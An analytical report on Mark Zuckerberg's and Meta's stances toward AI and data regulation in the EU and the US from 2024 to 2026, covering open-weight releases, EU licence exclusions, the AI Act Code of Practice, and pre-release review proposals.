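# Mark Zuckerberg on AI Regulation in Europe and the United States, 2024–2026

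## The rules in dispute and Meta's interest in them

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 and is chairman and chief executive of its parent company, Meta. Meta also owns Instagram and WhatsApp, and earns most of its revenue from advertising. Since 2023 it has also been one of the larger American developers of AI models. Laws on personal data affect that work because Meta trains its models partly on what people post. Laws on AI affect it in an unusual way because Meta lets anyone download some of its models for free, while most of its large American rivals avoid releasing their best models this way. Both kinds of law come from the European Union in Europe and mostly from individual states in the United States.

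### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs any use of information about an identifiable person. A company that wants to train a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) on such information needs a legal ground. It can ask for consent, or it can claim a "legitimate interest" that the rights of the people concerned do not override, in which case it must tell them and let them object. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. The drafters finished in 2016, before large language models existed, so much depends on how regulators, chiefly the Irish one in Meta's case, interpret the text. This question has already delayed Meta. In a proposal printed in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), a shareholder group, the National Legal and Policy Center, complained that Meta was now using a wide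 range of personal data for AI after a pause of roughly a year. The group also cited Meta's record GDPR fine of €1.2 billion, though that was for transferring Facebook data to the United States and was unrelated to AI.

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI directly. Much of it concerns particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter covers the makers of "general-purpose AI models". *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) summarises the legal definition as, roughly, a system trained on a large amount of data that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Meta's language models easily meet this definition. The makers' duties began on 2 August 2025. They must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and makers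 of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For Meta, 3% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion would be about $6 billion. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the consultancy Projective Group, so the later deadline covers Meta's older models but not those it has released since.

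The EU loosened other parts of the Act in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament adopted in June, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The duties on model makers became enforceable on schedule, and Meta has refused to sign the voluntary Code of Practice that shows one way of meeting them.

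### American law

The United States has no federal counterpart to either law. States can legislate on most matters that Congress has not taken over, and Congress has taken over very little of AI regulation. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted a bipartisan AI law within a year, a task that Fortune (2023) called "potentially impossible". Congress has since passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers sexual deepfakes, but as of early December 2026 it has passed no general AI law. Part of the reason is that most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. In many states, by contrast, one party holds the governor's office and both legislative chambers.

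The states acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Developers can hardly train a separate model for each state, so a strict law in one big state can set the terms for the whole country. This is why AI companies care so much about preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws.

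### Open weights, and why the rules affect them differently

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through a chatbot or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, inspect and modify the model, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.

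Zuckerberg usually calls this "open source". Many people dispute the label, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, because open-source software normally comes with what others need to rebuild it, and Meta does not publish its training data.

The same rule can affect a company quite differently depending on whether it sells access to a model or publishes the weights. Suppose a court finds that a company trained a model on material it had no right to use. A company that sells access can replace the model with a retrained version, while one that published the weights can also retrain, but copies of the old version stay on other people's machines. It also can't easily keep a published model out of one territory, except by excluding users there in the licence, as Meta has done in the EU with some of its models.

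Rules on release are harder on open weights for much the same reason. The owner of a service can start with a few users, watch what they do, add filters and shut it down if something goes wrong, but published weights can't be recalled. Any test the law requires therefore has to happen before release and allow for people who will remove the safeguards. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports that some competitors keep tighter control because anyone, including bad actors, can customise an open model. Defenders of open release answer that more people can also look for flaws and fix them.

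Liability is less clear. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot see how most people use the model and earns nothing from many of them, yet a law might hold it responsible for harm done with a version that a stranger altered. That seems unfair, but one could argue that because the company gives up all control when it releases the weights, it should be fully responsible for the decision to release them.

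The AI Act slightly favours open release by exempting the makers of freely licensed models from some documentation requirements. The exemption does not cover the most advanced models, and the Commission does not extend it to licences that restrict who may use a model or for what. Meta wants to compete with the most advanced models and attaches conditions to its licences, so it benefits little from the exemption.

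### Zuckerberg's views before August 2024

Zuckerberg asked for regulation well before Meta had a language model to protect. On 30 March 2019 the Washington Post published Zuckerberg's (2019) article *The Internet needs new rules. Let’s start in these four areas*. Papers in Germany, Ireland and France also ran it, according to DW's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg calls for internet regulation* (2019). He wanted rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (users' ability to move their data between services). On privacy, he praised the GDPR, hoped other countries would pass similar laws so that it could serve "as a common framework", and wanted governments to be able to sanction companies such as Facebook when they made mistakes.

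In the same article, which the Los Angeles Times (2019) also printed, he objected to "regulation that varies significantly by country and state" and wrote that the GDPR left questions open, including how it should apply to artificial intelligence. He was already complaining about unclear or patchwork rules in 2019, so later complaints of this kind don't by themselves show a reversal. But he did not worry in the article that the GDPR itself might hold back a new product.

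His next major statement came on 13 September 2023, at the closed Senate forum where Schumer was gathering ideas for his AI law. Meta published the prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). Zuckerberg agreed that Congress "should engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards", and called the government "ultimately responsible" for balancing the interests involved. He proposed no particular law. A large part of the text defends open release. He argued that American companies should set the standard the world uses (he mentioned a rival open model from Abu Dhabi), that developers can build in safeguards, that outside scrutiny makes software more secure, and that wide access helps smaller players. But he wrote that Meta were "not zealots about this" and did not open everything. The company would reconsider if AI came close to superintelligence, a hypothetical level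 beyond human ability.

By July 2024 he was much firmer. In a public letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", he wrote that open models would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", a line the software news site LWN quoted at the time. He also gave business reasons. He wrote that Meta does not depend on selling access to models, so releasing them "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for a closed competitor. He also did not want Meta to rely on another company's closed system after years of building phone apps under Apple's rules. These reasons are rather easier to believe than the public-spirited ones because they are self-interested and he stated them openly.

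### From Llama to Muse

That letter concerned Meta's Llama models, which launched in February 2023 and which outside developers could download and adapt. A year later, on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published another letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on Meta's website. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan treated this as a shift. It does depart from the 2024 letter, but it is less surprising after the Senate remarks, in which Zuckerberg had named the condition under which Meta would reconsider. He now believed that condition was close to being met.

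In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, but withheld its weights, citing safety. On 10 August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, which it had made by distillation (training them on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark). It also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg published a long essay on AI policy the same day.

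Meta kept the promise on 15 October by releasing the model's weights, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the model is Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, where Meta cannot switch it off. The licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms" and is free for many developers. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that it met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework.

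Three days earlier, though, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced a stronger series, available through an API. Its weights cannot have been public, because Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open-weight model. So Meta now publishes a strong model and holds back its strongest, which is closer to the "not zealots" remark of 2023 than to the 2024 letter. Meta has also begun to sell access to models, which weakens the argument that openness costs it nothing.

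Outsiders cannot easily tell why the April safety objection no longer applied in August. The reason may be the extra training, a commercial motive, or both. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### His control of Meta, and what counts as his view

Zuckerberg can settle such questions more or less alone. On 1 April 2026 he held 60.8% of the voting power in Meta, according to the company's proxy statement. He controls only about 13.5% of the shares, but nearly all of his carry ten votes each. At the annual meeting in May, a shareholder proposal against this two-class structure won 26.5% of the vote. The newsletter corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, calculated that it would have won 85.2% without his shares. A proposal for a report on Meta's use of data for AI won 10.2% and would still have failed without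 his shares, with 32.9%. In August he announced that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models, as Axios (2026) reported. That may prove a real check on him, although shareholders elect the board and he has most of the votes.

A statement by Meta is not necessarily Zuckerberg's opinion. His majority means he could overrule it, but he may not have written or read it, and he might have put it differently. Lawyers and lobbyists draft company positions with a particular regulator or bill in mind, and a chief executive may let one stand because he does not care much about it.

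The best evidence of what Zuckerberg thinks is therefore what he has said or signed himself, even if staff helped draft it. His own statements are sometimes hard to separate from Meta's. His August 2026 essay appeared in Meta's corporate newsroom with no byline, and the marketing news site PPC Land points out that only the closing signature, "Mark", identifies the author. Meta's statements and acts are weaker evidence of his views, though an act such as withholding a product carries more weight because the company gives something up. Press reports that rest on unnamed sources are weaker again, since a reader cannot judge what the source saw or wanted, but they are often the only evidence of what he says to politicians in private.

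## Europe: the 2024 op-ed, the withheld models and the unsigned code

### The op-ed with Daniel Ek

On 21 August 2024, three weeks after the AI Act entered into force, The Economist published an op-ed by Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, then chief executive of the Swedish music service Spotify. Zuckerberg and Ek (2024) argue in *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* that open-weight models spread power. If anyone can download a good model, they say, a few large companies can't control access to it, small firms get the technology cheaply and institutions keep control of their own data. They argue that Europe should gain more than most because it has more open-source developers than America, though they give no figures. In their view, overlapping laws and inconsistent enforcement by national regulators hold those developers back, so Europe should simplify its rules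 and enforce them in the same way everywhere.

Zuckerberg and Ek also argue that laws against "known harms" are necessary, but that "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" will stifle innovation. They never name the AI Act, though this argument seems aimed at it. Their main example is the GDPR. They write that regulators had told Meta to delay training on public posts by adults "not because any law has been violated but because regulators haven't agreed".

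The example supports the complaint about inconsistency fairly well. The GDPR is a regulation, so one text applies directly in every member state, and disagreement among regulators defeats much of its purpose. (The op-ed wrongly calls it a "directive", the kind of EU law that each state writes into its own.) But the example doesn't support the claim about theoretical harms. Meta was about to use real people's posts, and the GDPR dates from 2016 and covers personal data in general. Zuckerberg and Ek give no example of a rule against a hypothetical harm that had stopped anyone from doing anything. They could hardly have found one in the AI Act, since none of its obligations applied yet.

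Zuckerberg and Ek also make an odd pair. Siegler, in *Spotify & Meta Love Open Source AI and the DMA, Wait*, pointed to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts extra duties on the largest platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers". Ek championed the law for use against Apple, while Meta is itself a gatekeeper. Siegler thought the op-ed left the law out for that reason, and summed up the attitude as "regulation for thee, but not for me". This is a good objection to the op-ed's general account of what is wrong with European regulation, but a weaker one to the part about the GDPR, because people who disagree about one law can both be right about another. Siegler himself agreed that Europe needed clearer policies. He also suspected that Ek's staff had written most of the op-ed. If so, the phrasing may not be Zuckerberg's, though he was willing to sign it.

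Both men then signed an open letter with 47 other executives, academics and technologists. Out-Law News' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged* reports that the signatories criticized "inconsistent regulatory decision making" and wanted it to be easier to train models on European data. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, told GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* that the letter confused him because it never explained how the rules were inconsistent. He noticed that Meta was the only major AI company to sign. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, although the GDPR applied to them too. Meta had more at stake because it wanted to train on two decades of its own users' posts.

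### The dispute over European posts

In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train AI models on what its European users had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram, including photos and videos. The plan excluded private messages, according to Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch*. Meta relied on "legitimate interest" instead of consent, so users who objected would have to opt out. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries. Meta paused the plan in June at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company because its European headquarters is in Dublin.

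The two sides disagreed about whether an opt-out is enough. Meta argued that the posts were already public, that other developers trained on similar material, and that a model without European data would serve Europeans badly. noyb wanted Meta to ask for consent first. Someone who posted a holiday photo in 2012 could not have expected this use of it, and nobody can simply remove a photo from a trained model. The photo may also show people who have no account and don't know there is anything to object to. It was therefore misleading for Zuckerberg and Ek to write that nobody had broken the law, when no regulator had ruled either way.

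In July Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* says the company wanted to avoid charges, fines or a ban under privacy law, and notes that the text-only Llama 3.1 stayed available. Zuckerberg made the same point in the op-ed a month later, where he and Ek warned that European citizens would be "left with AI built for someone else".

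### What the licences allowed

Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024. The use policy printed with Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* withholds the rights to any multimodal model from people domiciled in the European Union and from companies with their "principal place of business" there. The restriction "does not apply to end users of a product or service" that contains such a model. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records a notice on Hugging Face, the site where most developers download open models, that Meta had disallowed access in the EU.

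Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the clause with only the version number changed. Europeans could still use the text-only models in Llama 3.2, but the Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 were all multimodal, so the clause barred European developers from using any of them.

Suppose a firm in Munich and a firm in Boston both want to use Llama 4 to build an app that reads photographed invoices. The Munich firm may not download the model, adapt it or build on it. The Boston firm may do all of this and then sell the app in Munich. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a company based outside the EU can use developers in its EU office, so the Boston firm may even have the work done in Munich. If its Munich team is a separate German company, however, that company may not take part in development or distribution. The original Munich firm can still buy and use the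 Boston firm's app.

The licence restricted European developers but had little effect on European consumers. This is a strange result, because Zuckerberg had just claimed to speak for those developers in the op-ed, which argued that open models would help them catch up.

### Did the stated reason hold up?

Much of the uncertainty about the GDPR that Meta had cited went away. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion accepting that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model if the developer passes a case-by-case test. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would resume its plan. In May the Irish regulator let it proceed after obtaining clearer notices and an easier objection form, and a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction. Meta began training on European posts on 27 May 2025.

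The exclusion did not end for the Llama models. Llama 4 came out about seven weeks before training resumed, so its clause was at least consistent with Meta's reason at the time. But Meta's FAQ still states the restriction on a page that also lists Muse Glimmer, a model from August 2026. This could be neglect, since Meta had moved on to newer models and had carried the clause forward without much thought before. When ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether the clause in the Llama 3.3 policy covered the 70-billion-parameter model, Meta replied that this model handled only text.

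The clause's territory is harder to explain. The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU, and Britain kept a nearly identical law after leaving. The clause excludes none of these countries, so a firm in Oslo could build on a model that a firm in Munich could not, even though the GDPR applied to both. Meta's lawyers can't have overlooked the difference, because another part of the same Llama 3.2 licence has special terms for licensees in "the EEA or Switzerland".

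Refusing a licence to the Munich firm would not cure a breach of the GDPR either. If Meta had trained a model unlawfully on Europeans' data, the breach would lie in the training, wherever Meta then published the weights. If it had not used such data, it is not obvious what the breach would be. Perhaps Meta's lawyers worried that Americans' public photos may well show Europeans, or that a European release would give regulators an easier target. Those worries are reasonable, but Meta didn't state them.

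Some observers blamed the AI Act instead. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggests that the Act's transparency requirements were behind the Llama 4 clause. That explanation would better match the territory the clause covers, but Meta's next release counts against it. The Act's duties for model makers began in August 2025, and Meta still brought its next multimodal model to the EU.

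That model was Muse Spark, which Meta put on the EU market on 8 April 2026, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the AI Act requires. The summary also confirms that the training data included public Facebook and Instagram posts. Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026) reports that people could use the model at launch wherever Meta offered its AI app and website, although some new features started in the United States. A year earlier, according to The Decoder, Meta had launched its assistant in 41 European countries without the ability to create images or answer questions about them.

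European developers can also use the smaller Muse Glimmer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists image input and the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no territorial exclusion. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, calling the model "markedly different from Llama, from a licensing perspective". The Munich firm can now build its invoice app on Muse Glimmer, though still not on Llama 4.

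The evidence partly supports the stated reason. New multimodal models did reach Europe after Meta could train on European posts, which is consistent with the GDPR dispute having been a real obstacle. But the dispute doesn't explain the form the exclusion took, and Zuckerberg was already using the missing models to argue for changing the rules a month before the first of these licences appeared. The legal worry was probably genuine, and the pressure on Brussels a welcome extra. It isn't clear how much each influenced the decision.

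### The Code of Practice

By the time training resumed, Meta was heading for a second dispute with Brussels, this time over the AI Act itself. The Act describes the duties of model makers in a few broad sentences. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail, in three chapters:

- The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model.
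- The copyright chapter commits signatories, among other things, to obey websites' machine-readable instructions to crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), not to bypass paywalls and to reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected works.
- The safety and security chapter concerns only models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced ones. Their makers write a framework for testing and containing dangers such as cyberattacks, and report on how they have applied it.

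Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then mostly checks whether the company follows the code. The Commission also promised that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments in the code into account when it sets a fine.

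A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, including the stricter ones that WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* lists for models with systemic risk. But it can't rely on the code to prove that it has met them, so it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them. The statement was Meta's, not Zuckerberg's, but it fits with Zuckerberg's call that January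 for the US government to push back against European rules.

A Commission spokesman replied that companies which did not sign would have to show compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny. Most of Meta's rivals signed in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Google signed but complained that parts of the code departed from EU copyright law and might expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright part an overreach. Meta was the only large American developer to reject all three chapters. Kaplan also cited a letter in which more than 40 European businesses had asked for a delay to the Act, including Mistral, which still signed the code.

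### Does the code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, but one can test his claim against the safety chapter's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes these rules. Measure 8.1 requires a company to define and assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a "healthy risk culture".

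Article 55, the corresponding part of the Act, contains none of this. It requires makers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. It lets companies decide how to divide up the work. Kaplan was right if "beyond the scope" means that the code contains specific demands that are missing from the Act's articles.

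However, recital 114 in the Act's preamble gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how a company might manage systemic risk. Recitals aren't binding, but they guide interpretation, and this one shows that legislators had such measures in mind. The Act also calls for codes of practice to spell out how companies should assess and manage these risks, so a code that only repeated Article 55 would be useless. Since the code is voluntary, a company that thinks four separate risk roles are excessive can manage the risks another way and defend its choice.

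How voluntary the code is in practice depends on how the Commission treats companies that decline to sign. If it asks them more questions whichever alternative they choose, the code becomes nearly binding, and the complaint about its scope gets stronger. "Far beyond" still seems an exaggeration for Measure 8.1, which a company of Meta's size could satisfy with an organisation chart and a budget.

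Kaplan's other complaint, about legal uncertainty, has held up better. The Commission published its study of these measures in October 2026, fifteen months after the code, when companies had already been working under it for over a year. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". But refusing to sign doesn't obviously make a company's position more certain, since the Act's own wording is even vaguer.

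### Compliance and enforcement since

Outsiders cannot see much of what Meta does to comply with the Act, because the technical documentation goes to regulators on request, but Meta must publish a summary of its training data. In its summary for Muse Spark, Meta states that it has not signed the code. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens (the small units into which developers divide data) each for text, for images and video, and for audio. It also discloses that it trained on people's interactions with the model.

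The summary gives little detail. Meta fills the official template's field for the most relevant internet domains it crawled with a reference to a general page about its crawlers. It gives the same reference where it should describe how it respects copyright holders' opt-outs. Rights holders cannot tell from these entries whether Meta used a particular website.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these documents using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed. In the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the summaries for Muse Spark, Muse Glimmer and Muse Image each get a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. That is poor, but most of Anthropic's graded models get the same marks and OpenAI's do only slightly better, and both companies signed the code.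 The best marks go to small developers such as France's Pleias and to the Swiss Apertus project. The grades reflect the judgement of researchers who want more disclosure than most companies offer. Still, they give no sign that Meta's refusal has made it less open than its rivals on this point. (The summary has its own mandatory template, so signing the code would not have changed much here.)

The Act's exemption for freely licensed models may now help Meta a little. Llama's licence did not qualify because it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. A threshold of that kind rules out the exemption, as The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* explains. Muse Glimmer's licence should qualify, though Meta would still need a copyright policy and a training summary for the model.

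The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the Commission's AI Office has been looking into the training summaries since the Commission gained its powers on 2 August 2026. The inquiry concerns compliance in general. The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case against Meta under the Act, but it is preparing for such cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which the five-year time limit for imposing a fine would restart after any of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years.

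The EU has so far acted more forcefully on Meta's AI business through competition law than through its AI rules. Meta had barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and later let them back in for a fee. In June 2026 the Commission ordered it to restore free access while an investigation continues, as Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports. The order can last up to three years, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The case does not involve the AI Act or the code, but Meta's restrictions are in tension with Zuckerberg's argument that open AI stops a few large players from controlling access.

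The 2026 amendments to the AI Act gave Meta little relief from the duties Kaplan complained about, leaving them on schedule. The Commission has moved much closer to Zuckerberg's position on the older complaint in the op-ed. In November 2025 it proposed amending the GDPR to state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object.

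## What Zuckerberg has asked of the US government

### Protection from foreign rules

Zuckerberg and Ek had addressed their complaints to Europeans, but on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Zuckerberg said that Meta would "work with President Trump to push back on governments around the world". He was speaking in a video announcing that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He also accused Europe of passing "an ever-increasing number of laws institutionalizing censorship" and of making it hard to build anything innovative there. Nearly all of this was about what people may post on social media, and only the remark about innovation could apply to AI.

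On Joe Rogan's podcast three days later, he said that the EU had fined American technology companies more than $30 billion over the past ten or twenty years, and compared the fines to a tariff. He wanted the US government to defend these companies because they were a strategic advantage for the country. The large fines came from competition and privacy law. None could have come from the AI Act, because its first obligations did not apply until that February.

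On Meta's earnings call on 29 January, Zuckerberg welcomed an administration that would "defend our values and interests abroad". Asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese maker of open-weight models, he said that the world would settle on one open-source standard and that it should be an American one. He didn't ask the government for anything in particular on the call.

The European Commission responded to the video within a day. A spokeswoman said that it "absolutely" refuted the claim of censorship and that EU law did not make platforms remove lawful posts. She was right about the text of the Digital Services Act, the law in question. But the act also requires the largest platforms to reduce vaguer risks, such as harm to civic debate, and a cautious company might delete lawful posts to be safe.

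Trump then did much of what Zuckerberg had asked for. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, he told officials to consider tariffs against countries that imposed digital taxes, fines or burdensome rules on American companies. On 25 August he threatened to impose tariffs and chip export limits on countries with digital taxes or laws on digital services and markets. Neither step targeted the AI Act. Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far*, published that month, describes the administration as fighting Zuckerberg's battles around the world, a year after Trump had threatened him with prison.

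The August threat is more closely linked to Zuckerberg than the February memorandum is. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that he had discussed digital taxes with Trump at the White House only days before the threat. The memorandum simply came six weeks after his video. Trump had already threatened France with tariffs over its digital tax in 2019, so he would not have needed Zuckerberg to suggest the idea.

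### Reviews before release

In the United States, the dispute has mostly been about whether the government should see new models before the public does. Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026. The draft included a voluntary testing programme in which companies might share a model with the government up to 90 days before release. Trump postponed the signing hours before the ceremony. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had spoken since the previous evening with Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI.

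Axios does not report what Zuckerberg said to Trump. Semafor cites unnamed people who said the three men had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Trump said he called it off because he disliked parts of it and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he may have needed little persuasion.

On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Quartz reported that it provided for a 30-day review. Zuckerberg thought even this was too slow. On 28 July the Wall Street Journal published his op-ed, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), and he told the paper that 30 or 60 days "actually is quite a meaningful amount of time" in such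 a fast-moving field. He thought the benefits of distributing AI widely outweighed the risks "by quite a margin".

### The proposals of August 2026

Two weeks later, he described what he wanted instead in a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He mainly proposes that AI companies lend the government engineers and give it training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials could then find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the finished model came out, without delaying its release.

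This is a real concession, because it would give officials a model earlier than the June order does. But developers add many abilities late in training, so officials might test an unfinished checkpoint, find nothing alarming, and miss what the final version can do. Zuckerberg also doesn't say what should happen if they do find something alarming, and they would have no power to delay the release. That matters most for open-weight models, which a company can't recall once they are released.

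Zuckerberg opposes "a rigid process and review timeline" for every model, arguing that the right delay depends on how far ahead American companies are. He concedes that taking longer may be safer if their lead is more than a few months. But a flexible process requires someone to decide each time, which gives an advantage to companies with good access to the president. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* makes this criticism of Washington's AI policy generally: officials spend weeks on a proposal, and then a chief executive speaks to Trump directly.

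Zuckerberg does want one strict rule, continued controls on chip exports, which he thinks have slowed foreign laboratories. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the controls a failure in 2025 because they had encouraged China to develop its own chips. Both men have a business interest in the policy, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and the controls hold back Meta's Chinese competitors but do Meta little harm.

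Zuckerberg does not want the government to ban foreign open-weight models. *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had already told the Financial Times a ban was "not an effective solution". In the essay he adds that a ban would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power in fewer companies. He would rather the government remove whatever makes American open models less competitive. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had signed a letter against restrictions on open-weight models in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its strong Kimi K3 model. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign, and according to Quartz they want stricter oversight of the most powerful systems for safety and national security reasons.

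One case from that summer supports Zuckerberg. Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese model to fight off an automated cyberattack because the safeguards in American models hindered its response. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) links to a report of the incident, and Zuckerberg alludes to it in his essay. The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model without a supplier's restrictions, but not that this freedom helps defenders more than attackers.

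Zuckerberg also wants looser rules on training data and distillation. He says that American companies face many restrictions on data that foreign ones don't, and defends "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". This principle suited Meta, which was trying to catch up with its competitors. Chan and Ortutay (2026) point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models, and that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of doing so.

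To reduce the risk of biological weapons, Zuckerberg would control physical materials more tightly and speed up the approval of new treatments. He thinks companies should keep reducing the risk in their models, but he would wait for "harmful examples" before changing strategy. He reasons that people have been able to make dangerous compounds for decades and have rarely done so. This is some evidence that few people want to, but weaker evidence about how many will be able to, since the worry is that AI will help people who previously lacked the skill. Waiting for a harmful example is also a poor plan if the first one could be a pandemic.

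In his last proposal, he encourages other AI companies to copy Meta's plan to have independent directors approve its release criteria and check each release against them. His reason is that he does not think he or anyone else should be "a sole decision-maker", and he says an industry-wide version of this oversight would help.

### Would a month's delay matter?

Much of this depends on Zuckerberg's claim that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could seriously endanger the country's lead. He argues that rivals copy new ideas within months, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". The Next Web objects that no public analysis compares the harms of a month's delay with its benefits.

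His arithmetic is right. If American models come out two months before comparable Chinese ones, a 30-day review halves that lead and a 60-day review removes it. But the delay doesn't accumulate, because if every model waits 30 days, the interval between releases stays the same. During the wait, the company can train its next model and the government can already use the one awaiting release. If releases waited a month, American companies would lose customers and the revenue they need to pay for more computing power, but the damage to the country's technical or military lead would be much smaller.

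The claim is also hard to reconcile with his view of distillation. Kahn reports speculation that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models. If a two-month lead is so valuable, Zuckerberg should worry about a practice that may help Chinese companies erase it. He could answer that Americans gain more from distillation than they lose, or that only Americans should be free to do it, but he makes neither argument.

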